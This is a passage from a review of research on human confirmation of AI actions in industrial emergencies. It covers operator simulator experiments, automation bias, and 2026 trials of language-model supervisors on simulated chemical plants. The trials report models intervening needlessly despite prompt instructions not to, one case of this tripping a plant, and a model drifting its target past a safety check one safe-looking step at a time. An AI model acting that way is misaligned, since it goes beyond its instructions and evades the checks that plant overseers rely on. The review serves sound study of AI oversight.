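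The time saved changed few outcomes. Nearly everyone in every group brought the first fault under control. In the second scenario, the estimated success rate was 86 per cent without AI and 91 per cent with it, a difference of about one person in a group of 21. But the AI group had less severe consequences in that scenario (p = 0.004) and set the pump more accurately (p = 0.001). The accuracy result needs some caution because the researchers measured accuracy as an error and entered zero, a perfect score, for six missing values.

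The time savings also have more than one cause. The AI detected faults early, which sometimes let participants act before an alarm sounded, and participants did not have to search for a procedure. A simpler system that only gave earlier warnings might have saved some of that time.

No group had an AI that acted by itself, so the experiment did not measure the effect of waiting for a person. But even a system that acted the moment the fault began could have brought forward the first control action by only 107 seconds on average in the first scenario and 63 seconds in the second. Success rates were already 91 per cent or more, so this would seldom have changed the result. Acting that much sooner could matter a great deal in the earlier gas-vessel example, where a 30-second difference can determine whether the unit trips.

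Researchers could use existing data to better estimate the delay that confirmation adds. *Experiment data* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes a public dataset that logs the simulation time of each recommendation and of the participant's response to it, including whether they accepted it. The time between the two would show how long participants took to decide, but the measure would be imperfect because they often forgot to click the button.

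### Little sign of a benefit in the alarm flood

In the third scenario, the AI group kept the reactor under control for 108 seconds less on average than group 3. The difference is not statistically significant, but an experiment with 21 people per group would detect a true difference of this size only about one time in three. The AI may have had no effect on how long operators kept control or may have shortened that time, but a large improvement is unlikely.

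Amazu and colleagues used two statistical models to estimate how often each group succeeded in the flood, and the models disagree about the AI.

| Group | Bayesian network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| 1: paper procedures, plain alarms | 22% | 31% |
| 2: paper procedures, prioritised alarms | 52% | 38% |
| 3: on-screen procedures, prioritised alarms | 36% | 43% |
| 4: the same, plus AI advice | 31% | 45% |

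The Bayesian network ranks the AI group third, while the logistic regression ranks it first. Much of this difference may arise because the regression gives the group number a single coefficient, which pushes its estimates towards a steady rise or fall from group 1 to group 4. The Bayesian network can treat each group separately, so it can show a peak at group 2. In either model the gap between groups 3 and 4 is about one participant or less, and a direct test of their error rates found no significant difference (p = 0.176).

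Prioritising the alarms had a clearer effect. Group 2 made fewer errors in the flood than group 1 (p = 0.034) and survived longer (p = 0.002). A plant that has not yet prioritised its alarms may do better to invest in that before an AI adviser.

The researchers' observations suggest why the advice was of limited use. The supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm and ignore the others, but none managed to. An AI suggestion competes for the same attention. Some participants tried to follow both the AI and the on-screen procedure, thought they conflicted, and stopped using the AI. Others skipped crucial steps in its advice.

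In one error unrelated to diagnosis, a participant trying to close a window pressed the emergency shutdown button because both were blue. Recommend-and-confirm would prevent some slips of this kind because the system would operate the valves, but a careless click on the approval button could start a whole sequence of actions.

Abbas and colleagues found that the AI group became less accurate during the alarm flood and reported a higher workload. They suggest two opposite remedies, neither of which they tested. One is to give the AI full autonomy, and the other is to let people handle such events manually when they cannot follow its recommendations closely. People who departed further from the AI's suggestions also tended to have worse outcomes, but this is not clear evidence for autonomy. Anyone overwhelmed by alarms would probably both ignore the advice and lose control of the reactor, even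 if following the advice would not have helped.

They also propose a system to detect when an operator is struggling. It uses a hidden Markov model, which infers a state that can't be observed directly from a sequence of observable events, such as alarms and mouse clicks. On data from the flood, the model predicted with 95.8 per cent accuracy which participants would fail. Under their proposal, the system could prompt the AI to offer to take over, but the operator would still have to approve. An operator too busy to follow advice may also be too busy to approve a takeover. Letting the AI act unless vetoed would avoid this problem, but after a false prediction the AI could take control from an operator who was coping well.

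### Whether operators understood the plant less well

Papers from the project report conflicting findings on how the AI affected situation awareness. The researchers measured it with the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), a questionnaire in which people rate their own awareness after each scenario, and the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), in which people answer questions during the scenario. The researchers scored the SPAM answers from 1 to 5.

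Mietkiewicz and colleagues compared 23 people without AI to 25 with it. They found no significant difference in self-ratings, but the AI group scored lower on questions asked during the task (p < 0.01). They suggest that the AI group relied too much on the system, and that people who worked through a procedure took longer but learned more about the fault.

Abbas and colleagues appear to have used data from the same two groups. They state in their abstract and conclusion that awareness increased with AI, and in the conclusion they cite the self-ratings and eye-tracking as evidence. But in their results the AI group scored lower on both SART and SPAM, and in their discussion they also write that awareness fell. The paper's data therefore give little support to the claim that awareness increased.

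The evidence for a fall also has a weakness, because people with and without AI support answered different questions, which Amazu and colleagues list. People without AI had to say which alarm needed checking first, and later why a particular alarm had sounded. People with AI had to say what the AI's suggestion was about and whether it was clear. The groups without AI answered at about the sixth, eighth and twelfth minutes, while the AI group answered immediately after particular actions. The scorers must have known from the questions who had AI support.

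However, the wording cannot explain the whole difference, because the AI group also scored significantly lower on the third question, which was the same for everyone. It asked what would change in the plant after the action they had just taken. The AI group may have had less time to see the effects of its actions, so timing could account for some of the gap. The AI probably did reduce awareness, but the experiment gives no reliable estimate of how much.

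Abbas and colleagues also found that, within the AI group, people who followed the advice more closely scored higher on SPAM. This does not show that advice improves awareness, because two of the three questions for this group were about the advice itself, and anyone who had paid attention to it would have found them easier to answer.

The effect on workload was smaller than the papers' abstracts suggest. Mietkiewicz and colleagues found no significant difference in overall workload (p = 0.59), although participants who received AI recommendations felt less frustrated (p = 0.02). Their heart rates were also slightly lower, but the difference was only borderline significant.

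### What student samples and short sessions can show

The experiment is most useful for comparing displays. All the groups had similar training and faced the same faults in the same order, so the large time savings in the first two scenarios are good evidence that this kind of advice helps beginners. The fixed order makes it harder to compare the scenarios, because every group reached the alarm flood last, with more practice but perhaps also more fatigue.

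The times may not apply to professional operators, because participants rated their familiarity with control rooms at an average of only 2 on a five-point scale. An experienced operator might recognise a failed nitrogen valve without help and gain less from the AI, or might spot poor advice sooner.

The project's data on experience are mixed. Among six members of the AI group whom Abbas and colleagues examined closely, the one with the most industrial experience relied on the written procedures, and the one with the least relied on the AI alone. But across the whole sample, people who knew more about control rooms tended to find the AI more helpful. Only a trial with working operators could settle how experience affects their response to AI recommendations.

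A two-hour session also leaves out the long quiet periods of real control-room work. Each fault began one minute into the scenario, and participants knew that something would go wrong. A professional operator may go months without an emergency and in that time lose practice or learn to accept the AI's advice without checking it.

Abbas and colleagues did not set out to test bad advice either. They treated the AI's suggested settings as ideal and measured how far participants strayed from them, so someone who rightly rejected a poor suggestion would have counted as making an error. The experiment therefore does not estimate how many wrong recommendations an operator would catch, although the value of human confirmation depends on that figure.

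## Experiments comparing automation that advises with automation that acts

In the formaldehyde experiment, the AI diagnosed the fault and people carried out the response. In a study of ethylene operators in Canada, a program carried out most of the response, and the operators had to find a hidden fault.

### A program that makes the moves

The Center for Operator Performance ran the study with researchers from Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University. According to Chemical Processing's *How Good Are Techniques For Handling Abnormal Situations?* (2021), 11 working operators, averaging about seven years' experience, used a high-fidelity simulator of the cold section of their process.

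Each scenario began when the compressor that circulates propylene refrigerant tripped. The operator then had to isolate the plant by closing valves, stopping pumps and sending excess gas to the flare. During this work, one valve stayed open although the screen showed it as closed, and the operator had to notice the fault. The whole response took about 120 moves by hand and about eight with a program called "safe park".

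The researchers also varied the alarms. The original design produced about 250 alarms, and a redesign that took account of the plant's state produced about five. Every operator worked with each combination of alarms and automation, in random order, and a different valve failed each time. A journal version, *Impact of alarm management and automation on abnormal operations* (2022), also lists an intermediate alarm design.

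Safe park reduced both flaring and operators' reported workload. The redesigned alarms reduced workload but made almost no difference to flaring. Chemical Processing reports reductions of 35 to 70 per cent in response time, workload and flaring, but this range covers safe park and the alarms together, so the reductions cannot all be attributed to safe park. The researchers also stopped counting flared gas once the operator had found the faulty valve. A lower total could therefore mean a quicker search, a better-controlled shutdown or both.

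Safe park is scripted automation, not AI. Engineers chose its steps in advance for a known event and tested them on the simulator. The operators also had two advantages they would not have in an emergency: they knew beforehand that the compressor would trip and a valve would fail, and their site had used the program for about 20 years.

The study suggests that automation saves the most time by removing manual moves, though it did not compare waiting for approval with acting at once. If a manual move takes five seconds, removing 112 of them saves more than nine minutes, while a single approval takes 20 or 30 seconds. In a long shutdown like this one, a program that waited for one approval and then carried out the sequence would keep nearly all of the time saved.

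### A wrong diagnosis after 18 right ones

Safe park did what its designers intended in every scenario, so the study could not show how operators respond when automation is wrong. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch tested this in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012), using AutoCAMS, a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. The system regulates oxygen, cabin pressure and other conditions by itself until a valve, sensor or other component fails. The operator then has to find the cause, order the right repair and control the affected part by hand during the one-minute repair. Meanwhile, the operator has to record carbon dioxide levels and respond to an icon that appears at random.

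The participants were 56 engineering students, in four groups of 14. One group worked without an aid. For the second group, the aid only gave a diagnosis. For the third, it also listed actions for the participant to carry out by hand. For the fourth, it carried out the whole response once the participant confirmed it (recommend-and-confirm). The researchers warned everyone that the aid was not perfect and told them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. During the experiment, the aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong.

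| Aid | Average time from alarm to correct repair order | Average time oxygen was out of range | People who followed the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 28.3 s | 143 s | 6 of 14 |
| Diagnosis and advice | 28.5 s | 138 s | 7 of 14 |
| Recommend-and-confirm | 20.9 s | 103 s | 5 of 14 |

When the aid was right, people who had one identified almost every fault correctly, compared with 91 per cent for the group without an aid. The recommend-and-confirm group was the fastest and reported the largest fall in workload. It also controlled oxygen better than the diagnosis-only group and the advice group, although the difference from the advice group was not quite statistically significant.

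All three aids showed the same diagnosis, so the recommend-and-confirm group was probably faster because it accepted the diagnosis sooner. Confirming with one click may also have taken less time than choosing a repair from a menu. But this group checked less thoroughly on the most complex faults, where two causes looked alike until the participant tried a control action and watched the result. It skipped more of these tests than the other groups did.

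When the aid's diagnosis was wrong, 18 of the 42 people with an aid followed it. In the group without an aid, 13 of 14 people diagnosed the same fault correctly. The form of the aid made no significant difference, but with only 14 people in each group, only a very large difference would have been detectable.

Of the 18 people who missed the error in the aid's diagnosis, seven trusted the aid and did not check. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong. People who caught the error spent longer than usual on each reading, while those who missed it spent the same time as before.

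In another experiment, with 88 students who all used recommend-and-confirm, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation after the wrong diagnosis and asked participants what they had seen. Eleven had followed the diagnosis. Six of them had not checked all the necessary readings. Four had opened all the readings but could not recall them correctly, and three of the four remembered a normal nitrogen flow when it had been much too low. Only one knew that the readings contradicted the diagnosis and followed it anyway.

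People can therefore show automation bias even when they have been told to check the automation. A company could record which screens an operator opened before approving an action, but this would not prove that the operator had taken in what was on them.

No group in these experiments used act-unless-vetoed. Manzey and colleagues describe an earlier study by Lorenz and colleagues (2002) that compared it with an aid that only advised, on a similar task. People with the veto spent more time checking the diagnosis and did better when the aid later broke down completely. The veto period had a fixed length, so they could not speed up the repair by agreeing quickly. People using recommend-and-confirm can, which gives them a reason to check less. However, the two groups in the study worked under different time pressure and improved a great deal with practice, so it is weak evidence that a veto makes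 people more careful.

A veto also makes it harder for the operator to decide when to step in. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods studied proposals to turn air traffic controllers into "managers of exceptions". They called the controllers' position a dilemma because stepping in early means acting with little evidence that anything is wrong, while waiting for evidence leaves less time to act on it.

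### Loss of practice

At the end of the first AutoCAMS experiment, the researchers took the aids away. The groups that had carried out the actions by hand controlled oxygen better than they had at the start. The recommend-and-confirm group did slightly worse than at the start, after only two hours with the aid. Its members had not become slower at diagnosing faults, so their performance declined only in the part of the work that the program had done for them.

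The effect was small, but a plant operator might use such a system for years. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2000) describes a related problem in which pilots who have learned a procedure may be unable to recall it when they need it, particularly if they seldom use it. Emergency actions in a plant are also rare, and an operator would have to perform them by hand if the AI failed.

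Loss of practice may also have affected the safe-park results. Operators who had relied on the program for years had probably made few of the 120 moves by hand outside training, which would have made the program look better relative to the manual condition.

Most experiments are too short to measure such changes. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people and found that only 51 addressed how behaviour changes with repeated use. They propose measuring a "skilling effect", which compares people who lose a tool after using it with people who never had it. Researchers would estimate it by randomly assigning some participants to start or stop using the tool at different times. A plant could use its training simulator to withdraw the AI from some crews and compare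 them with crews that had always worked without it.

### Whether professional operators show the same pattern

Many researchers expect more automation to help more while it works and do more harm when it fails. They call this the "lumberjack effect", because taller trees fall harder. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, summarises the main evidence, a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, most of them with students. As automation increased, routine performance improved and workload fell, but situation awareness also fell, and people performed worse after the automation broke down.

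On a scale from −1 to 1, the average correlation between the amount of automation and performance was 0.51 in routine work and −0.34 after a breakdown. The calculation used only the rank order of the conditions in each experiment, so it shows the direction of the effect but not its size in seconds or errors.

The trade-off looked sharpest where automation went from analysing information to choosing actions. That would count against recommend-and-confirm as well as autonomous response, because the AI chooses the action in both designs. However, the result for breakdowns at this boundary appears to come from only two experiments, both by Manzey's group in Berlin and one of them the AutoCAMS experiment above.

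Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the same trade-off among licensed nuclear crews who followed procedures with different amounts of automation in a full-scope simulator. The crews' situation awareness rose with more automation, and the expected effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear.

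Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. In the failure scenarios, a valve in the plant failed to close, while the automated procedure system kept working. The situation-awareness measure asked crews which plant measurements were important, not what their values were. With eight crews in each condition, the study could also have missed a real effect. The crews' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them further "out of the loop".

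The objection about the valve is valid, but it also makes the study more relevant to one kind of emergency. An operator facing a stuck valve usually has automation that still works. In that situation, the nuclear crews did no worse with more automation, and the ethylene operators did better. Neither study shows what professionals do when the automation is wrong, so the best evidence on that question still comes from studies of students.

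In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe tested experts in a complex simulation with three realistic levels of automation, and reports that the results confirm some findings from simpler laboratory tasks.

None of these experiments involved a language model. *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* (catlab, 2026) notes that researchers established the classic effects with trained operators in bounded domains, and leaves open whether they apply to generative AI. The paper is about untrained members of the public, whereas a control room has trained operators and a bounded task, so the older findings are more likely to apply there. But a language model can give a fluent explanation for a wrong diagnosis, which the AutoCAMS aid could not, and this might make its errors harder to catch.

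### Whether a confirming operator is an independent check

In the first AutoCAMS experiment, 43 per cent of people who saw a wrong diagnosis from the aid misdiagnosed the critical fault, compared with 7 per cent of those without an aid. People who argue for confirmation often assume that the operator is a safeguard separate from the automation, but if that were true, the two rates would be about the same.

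Suppose an AI gets 5 per cent of faults wrong. With an independent check, about 0.4 per cent of all faults would lead to a wrong repair, compared with about 2 per cent at the experiment's rate of 43 per cent. That rate is more than four times HSE's typical operator failure rate of one in ten.

A dependent check can still be useful. People with an aid caught more than half of its errors and rejected almost none of its correct diagnoses. At these rates, a person would do better with the aid than without it if the aid was right more than about 80 to 85 per cent of the time. In the recommend-and-confirm group, nine of 14 people (64 per cent) caught the error. This is close to the 60 per cent assumed in the earlier break-even example, but with so few people the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 85 per cent.

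Experienced professionals also miss errors of this kind. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a conflict, either because an instruction had incompatible goals or because the aircraft's automation was going to carry it out inappropriately. The automation needed the pilots' consent to act, but they often failed to notice the conflict and let the action go ahead, especially under time pressure. They missed problems in how the automation would carry out an instruction more often than incompatible goals, and most often when the automation did more than they expected.

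Olson and Sarter attribute these failures to poor feedback from the automation and to the difficulty of predicting what it would do next. Their explanation and the AutoCAMS results together suggest what an operator needs to check a recommendation properly.

The operator has to see evidence that could prove the AI wrong. If a pressure sensor is drifting, that evidence could be a second gauge or the compressor's power use. The screen also has to show everything the plan will do. An operator approving "open the recycle valve" may not realise that the same approval will close an isolation valve two steps later.

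To make much use of the evidence for a diagnosis, an operator has to know which readings should change if the diagnosis is right, which should change if it is wrong, and how the plant will react to each step. Operators may lose this knowledge if the AI makes every diagnosis, so a plant that relies on their confirmation has to keep them practised at the work they are checking.

The check also takes time. AutoCAMS participants spent about 21 to 28 seconds on each fault, close to the 20 or 30 seconds allowed for approval in the earlier gas-vessel example. But they usually had to compare only two to four readings, on a small system they had just spent hours studying. A real compression unit has more readings and alarms. Some faults need an active test, such as moving a valve slightly to see whether the pressure reading responds, and an operator with 30 seconds may not have time for it.

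### Ways to make the check stronger

Training is the remedy with the clearest experimental support. In the AutoCAMS experiment with 88 students, half saw the aid make a mistake at the start of the session. When it made another at the end, two of these 44 people followed it (4.5 per cent), compared with nine of the 44 who had never seen it fail (20 per cent). The 4.5 per cent rate is below HSE's one in ten and close to the error rate of people without an aid in the first experiment.

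Trust in the aid recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses, but the more careful checking lasted the whole session. Nobody knows whether it would last for months. A plant could repeat the lesson by including wrong recommendations in its regular simulator drills. Operators would not learn to doubt the AI from drills in which the equipment fails but the AI is always right.

The effect of experience also helps explain why it is hard to give one figure for the share of errors that people catch. In two earlier studies that Manzey and colleagues cite, 21 per cent and 75 per cent of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. Across all these experiments, the share who caught the error ranges from 25 to about 95 per cent. Depending on that share, and with the other figures in the earlier break-even example unchanged, confirmation would break even when a wrong action did between 1 and 3.8 times as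 much harm as a missed one. A company would need to measure the share for its own operators and system.

Better displays might also help, but the results are mixed. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) ran three experiments with licensed nuclear crews. In two, showing what automatic controllers and protections were doing to individual components improved performance. The benefit did not recur in the third, where the automation carried out whole procedures and had its own displays. That experiment is closer to the case of an AI managing an emergency.

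There is also little research on how people use this kind of display to approve the automation's proposals. Only six of the studies (35 per cent) in the systematic review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* asked people to respond to such proposals. Several of the six had them choose a plan for a group of unmanned vehicles, which has little in common with stopping a runaway rise in pressure.

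A display could also give the evidence without recommending an action. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots dealt with ice on the wings or the tail. Wrong information harmed their decisions more when the aid also recommended a response than when it only identified the type of icing. There was no such difference in AutoCAMS. Leaving out the recommendation would also lose much of the speed the AI is meant to provide, so this approach suits slow faults better than fast ones.

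Approving a whole sequence at once saves time and reduces the number of requests, which may help the operator take each one seriously. But the pilots' results point to a risk, because a long sequence gives the automation more chances to do something the operator did not expect. A reasonable compromise would be one approval for the steps that are easy to reverse and a separate one before any step that is hard to reverse, such as stopping the compressor. The operator could then focus their limited attention on the decision where a mistake would do the most harm.

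The last remedy is to change the AI's authority as conditions change. Rieth, Onnasch and Hagemann (2024), in *Adaptable automation for a more human-centered work design?*, distinguish "adaptable" automation, in which the operator decides when to hand over tasks, from "adaptive" automation, in which the system decides. Only adaptive automation would help an operator who is too busy to hand anything over.

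Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, combined 35 studies of automation that changes its level of support. On average, this automation reduced workload by about half a standard deviation and improved task performance by about a third of a standard deviation. Safety and failure handling improved by about 0.3 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 0.05 to 0.55. The baselines included both fixed automation and manual work, so some of the gain may come from having automation at all rather than from changing its level.

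What triggers the change seems to matter. Johnson found the largest benefits when the system responded to the operator's state, such as high workload, and the smallest when it responded to poor performance. People who had just made a mistake could find a sudden takeover frustrating and trust the system less. Johnson also found almost no evidence on skills. None of the studies measured long-term retention, and the two that tested people's manual performance afterwards gave mixed results.

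*NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for nuclear control rooms in which one program identifies the initial fault from 33 plant measurements and another matches the emergency procedure to the controls on the operator's screens. A computer model of human memory and attention then estimates how long the operator will need and where they may get confused. A language model helps estimate the probability of human error. If the combined risk exceeds a set limit, a "safety gate" prevents the AI from acting without human approval.

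Xiao and colleagues report that, on a reactor simulator, the framework predicted problems caused by the interface and restrained unsafe recommendations. Its AI therefore has less authority when the operator is struggling. The reasoning is that an overloaded operator is less likely to notice a bad action by the AI, so the AI should not act without permission. Abbas and colleagues suggested the opposite for alarm floods, which was to give the AI full autonomy.

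But the gate then depends on approval from the person its own model predicts will make a mistake. The results from the pilots suggest that this approval would often be a poor check. It would be more reliable if the system first moved the plant to a condition it could hold for several minutes, giving the operator time to look at the evidence. Some chemical processes allow this, but a turbine that has just lost its load does not.

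## Trials of language-model supervisors on simulated chemical plants

If the people who confirm an AI's recommendations often check them poorly, software might do part of the checking. In several trials published in 2026, language models responded to faults on simulated chemical plants without an operator's approval. In most of these trials, a program checked each action before carrying it out.

### From plant data to action

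In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) simulated a plant that makes acetone from isopropyl alcohol in a reactor and purifies it in a distillation column. In one simulated fault, the pump that returns liquid to the top of the column stops. Without a response, the plant shuts down about seven minutes later. The steps their system takes are typical of the other trials.

A program first condenses the plant's measurements into a summary. The program compares 42 signals with a statistical model of normal operation and confirms a fault when three samples in a row look abnormal. In a test of this pump failure, confirmation took up to two minutes. The summary lists the most unusual readings, the active alarms and any pumps that have stopped. Alhazmi's version also estimates how long each measurement will take to reach its trip limit, as in the gas-vessel example.

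The system then diagnoses the fault by ranking the faults on a fixed list, using either simple rules or a language model. It looks up the affected equipment and possible responses in a database of the plant. The language model then proposes up to three commands. It can propose changing a setpoint or the production rate, starting a standby pump, requesting an auxiliary operation such as emergency cooling, or doing nothing. For this fault, it should propose starting the standby pump.

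Software checks each of the model's proposals and returns any it rejects, with the reason. The plant's simulated safety instrumented system (SIS) is separate from this loop and can override any command from the model or the ordinary controllers. The model cannot change trip limits or disable protective functions.

In *ADMITBench*, Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026) explain why a model's recommended action needs to be checked separately from its diagnosis. A model might correctly identify a loss of reactor cooling but recommend a response that breaks a procedure, relies on a suspect flow meter or comes too late. It may also be right to hold the plant steady and call for help even if it has not found the cause.

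### Few trips, but no fewer than conventional control

Alhazmi tested language models on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated plant in which a reactor, a condenser, a separator, a compressor and a stripper all affect one another. The stripper, the last vessel, removes unreacted material from the liquid product. Each system tested faced 13 disturbances, three times each with different measurement noise, for a total of 39 runs of 48 simulated hours each.

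The models began each run with only basic control, without the composition loops that keep the reactants in the right proportions or the override loops that cut production as the pressure nears its limit. Both are standard in conventional control, but real plants often run without them, for example when an instrument that measures composition is out of service. The models could switch on either set of loops.

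Alhazmi compared the models with full conventional control, with both parts running from the start, and with a script of nine alarm-response rules. The script worked from the same summary as the models and had the same permitted actions and checks. In the table, "quiet" runs are those with the five disturbances that need no action.

| System | Runs that tripped (of 39) | Quiet runs with an intervention (of 15) | Final diagnosis correct | Average production (m³) |
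|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic control | 15 | 0 | – | 754 |
| Full conventional control | 0 | 0 | – | 1,123 |
| Nine-rule script | 0 | 4 | 8% | 961 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high reasoning effort | 0 | 9 | 67% | 999 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, low reasoning effort | 1 | 7 | 69% | 987 |
| GLM-5.2 | 2 | 12 | 38% | 1,001 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0 | 12 | 64% | 1,058 |

The models prevented nearly all the trips that occurred under basic control. But full conventional control prevented all of them, never intervened unnecessarily, and produced 6 to 14 per cent more than the models, which tended to cut production as a precaution. In the runs that tripped under basic control, Sonnet at high effort kept the peak pressure slightly lower than full control did, but it fed the reactor about 19 per cent less material.

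A further test without language models suggests why so many systems avoided trips. Alhazmi applied a single fixed response to each of 64 other disturbances. Switching on the override loops kept the plant running in every case across the five types of disturbance he reports. The permitted actions therefore included one that worked without a diagnosis, so avoiding trips was a fairly easy test.

The models clearly beat the script at diagnosis, but Sonnet at high effort got its first diagnosis right in only 10 of 39 runs, compared with 26 for its last. The first routine check could coincide with the start of the disturbance, so the model may have had little evidence by then. Even so, an operator asked to approve its first recommendation would usually have seen the wrong cause next to it. The model also changed its diagnosis during runs, and it reached the right one and kept it in only 22.

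These disturbances left plenty of time for an operator to confirm an action. In one typical case, the feed composition changed two hours into the run, and the plant under basic control tripped about four hours later. A 30-second approval would take about 0.2 per cent of those four hours. The trial is therefore evidence about whether a language model can choose sensible actions, but it gives little reason to let one act without human confirmation.

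### Acting when nothing needed doing

Across the four configurations, the models intervened unnecessarily in 40 of the 60 quiet runs, even though their prompt included an instruction to leave self-correcting disturbances alone and their summary included an exact six-hour forecast of what would happen if they did nothing.

Thirty-nine of these 40 interventions did not trip the plant. They would still be a problem under recommend-and-confirm, because operators would be asked to approve actions the plant did not need. Operators who found that approving them did no harm might start to approve everything.

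The other intervention tripped a plant that would otherwise have kept running. The feed composition was varying at random and the reactor pressure was still close to normal, but GLM-5.2 diagnosed a combination of faults. Between 4.0 and 9.6 hours into the run, it switched on the override loops, cut production by a quarter, switched on the composition loops and moved setpoints for the reactor and its pressure. Each action passed its check, but together the five set off a slow surge of liquid between the vessels. At 16.5 hours, the liquid level in the stripper fell so low that the plant tripped.

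The check missed this because its forecasts covered only six hours. The forecast for the last action ended at about 15.6 hours, nearly an hour before the trip. A forecast made after 10.5 hours should have shown the trip, but the check ran only when the model proposed a change, and GLM-5.2 made no further accepted changes.

The stripper's level also caused the other two trips. In one, Sonnet at low effort misdiagnosed a composition problem as a sticking valve and adjusted the vessel levels before it switched on the composition loops. In the other, GLM-5.2 made the right diagnosis, but half an hour later it changed the diagnosis to a loss of feed, which had not happened, and moved setpoints in response.

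The checks may have contributed little for the best-performing models. Sonnet at high effort still avoided every trip when Alhazmi removed the forward simulation, and again when he removed all the checks. The simulation had rejected none of Sonnet's high-effort proposals and only two proposals across all four configurations, both in the low-effort run, which still ended in a trip.

Alhazmi recommends a stricter rule that would block any action if the forecast shows that the plant would stay within its limits and on target without it. In a small pilot on four disturbances, a cautious version of this rule reduced the share of time the system ran without handing over to an operator from 100 per cent to about 41 per cent. He also recommends checking sequences of actions and comparing the plant's real response with the predicted one. If the two differ, control would pass to an operator or to fixed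 logic that moves the plant to a safe operating point.

### Drift that looks safe at every step

*Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) found a similar weakness on a different plant. Every five minutes, a language model set purity targets for the top and bottom of a distillation column. A program then simulated the next 30 minutes and blocked any target that would take the column beyond any of nine fixed limits.

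After the feed flow rose by 20 per cent and the purity drifted, the model began to treat the drifted purity as its new target in six of ten unchecked runs at one operating point. It then followed the purity further from the correct target. The check could not catch this early because each new target looked safe for the next 30 minutes. It intervened once the drift approached a limit, but held the column at the last target it had approved, which was already wrong.

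The check still reduced the accumulated error in the worst runs from about 11.5 to 0.8 on Rosenthal's scale. But none of the runs he examined, with or without the check, returned to the original target within the hour. Adding one clarifying instruction to the prompt worked better, and the drift then occurred in none of ten runs.

Of the check's 590 blocks, 534 occurred because its upper limit for purity at the top of the column was 99 per cent, the same as the required purity. The ordinary controllers overshot this limit by less than a tenth of a percentage point, which was enough for a violation. Some of these blocks replaced a poor target with the correct one, but 221 blocks rejected the correct target and then substituted the same target. At one operating point, the check rejected the first target in all 50 runs, and every run ended there because there was no earlier target to fall back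 on.

An experienced operator would probably have noticed that the target conflicted with the limit and asked an engineer to fix it. If each block had instead required an operator's decision, the operator would have faced a stream of nuisance alarms.

Rosenthal also found that the model was worse than a conventional predictive controller at holding the column steady after a disturbance. Its error was about ten times the controller's, and a second model's error was nearly twice the controller's. The model did better than the controller when the column started far from its target, but that is a different task from responding to a fault.

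### Five ways to check an action

Vyas and Mercangöz made the most direct comparison of checking methods. They ran 20 scenarios on their acetone plant, half with a single fault and half with two or three. Without a language model, the plant stopped in 18 of the scenarios. They then tested four small language models, each with five levels of checking.

Every proposal had to pass a basic test that the command existed, referred to real equipment and stayed within the permitted range. With no further check, the system carried out the first proposal that passed.

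When a language model checked the proposed commands, it was the same model that had proposed them, run in a separate call. It read the commands, the plant's condition, the diagnosis and the plan. It judged whether the action addressed the fault, moved the process in the right direction, stayed clear of protective limits and was proportionate to the problem.

For the simulation check, a program copied the plant's current state and ran it forward for 30 minutes with the proposed action. A proposal passed if it cleared the signs of the fault for at least two minutes without crossing a limit or causing a new high-priority alarm. If no proposal passed, the program could choose the one that best avoided or delayed a trip, provided it was better than doing nothing. The program would then check again ten minutes later.

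The rule-based check came from the ADMITBench framework. The model had to fill in a record of its evidence, the hazard and the procedure it was following. Fixed rules then tested whether the record was complete, whether the evidence appeared in a log of real plant data, and whether procedures allowed the action in the plant's current condition. For example, opening the reactor's vent valve required evidence about pressure and a plan for recovery. The rules did not predict what the action would do to the plant.

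The last method added a 30-minute simulation to the rules. It measured the margin to each protective limit, which for an upper limit is

margin = (limit − value) / (limit − normal value)

The margin is 1 in normal operation and 0 at the limit. In the compressor example, with a normal pressure of 60 bar and a trip at 67, a pressure of 65 bar leaves a margin of 0.29. The check rejected any proposal that would cross a limit or reduce the smallest margin by more than 0.2 compared with doing nothing. For example, if the compressor would peak at 65 bar without any action, the check would reject a proposal that raised the peak to 66.5 bar, where the margin is 0.07.

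Rules and simulation catch different mistakes. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, give the example of a temperature target that is within its permitted range but impossible to reach because the cooling is already at full capacity. A rule about ranges would allow the target, but a simulation would show that the temperature does not fall. Checking rules takes almost no time, while simulation can account for most of the decision time.

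### What the checks changed

The table shows how many of the 20 scenarios ended in a plant stop. In the "repeated" column, the model could make a new decision every five minutes while the fault lasted. In the other columns, it made one decision per fault, and another only if a new high-priority alarm sounded or another pump failed.

| Check | GPT-5 nano, repeated | GPT-5 nano | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.2 3B | Average seconds per decision |
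|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 13 | 8–138 |
| Second model | 11 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 15 | 20–164 |
| Simulation | 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 12 | 109–405 |
| Rules | 5 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 28–219 |
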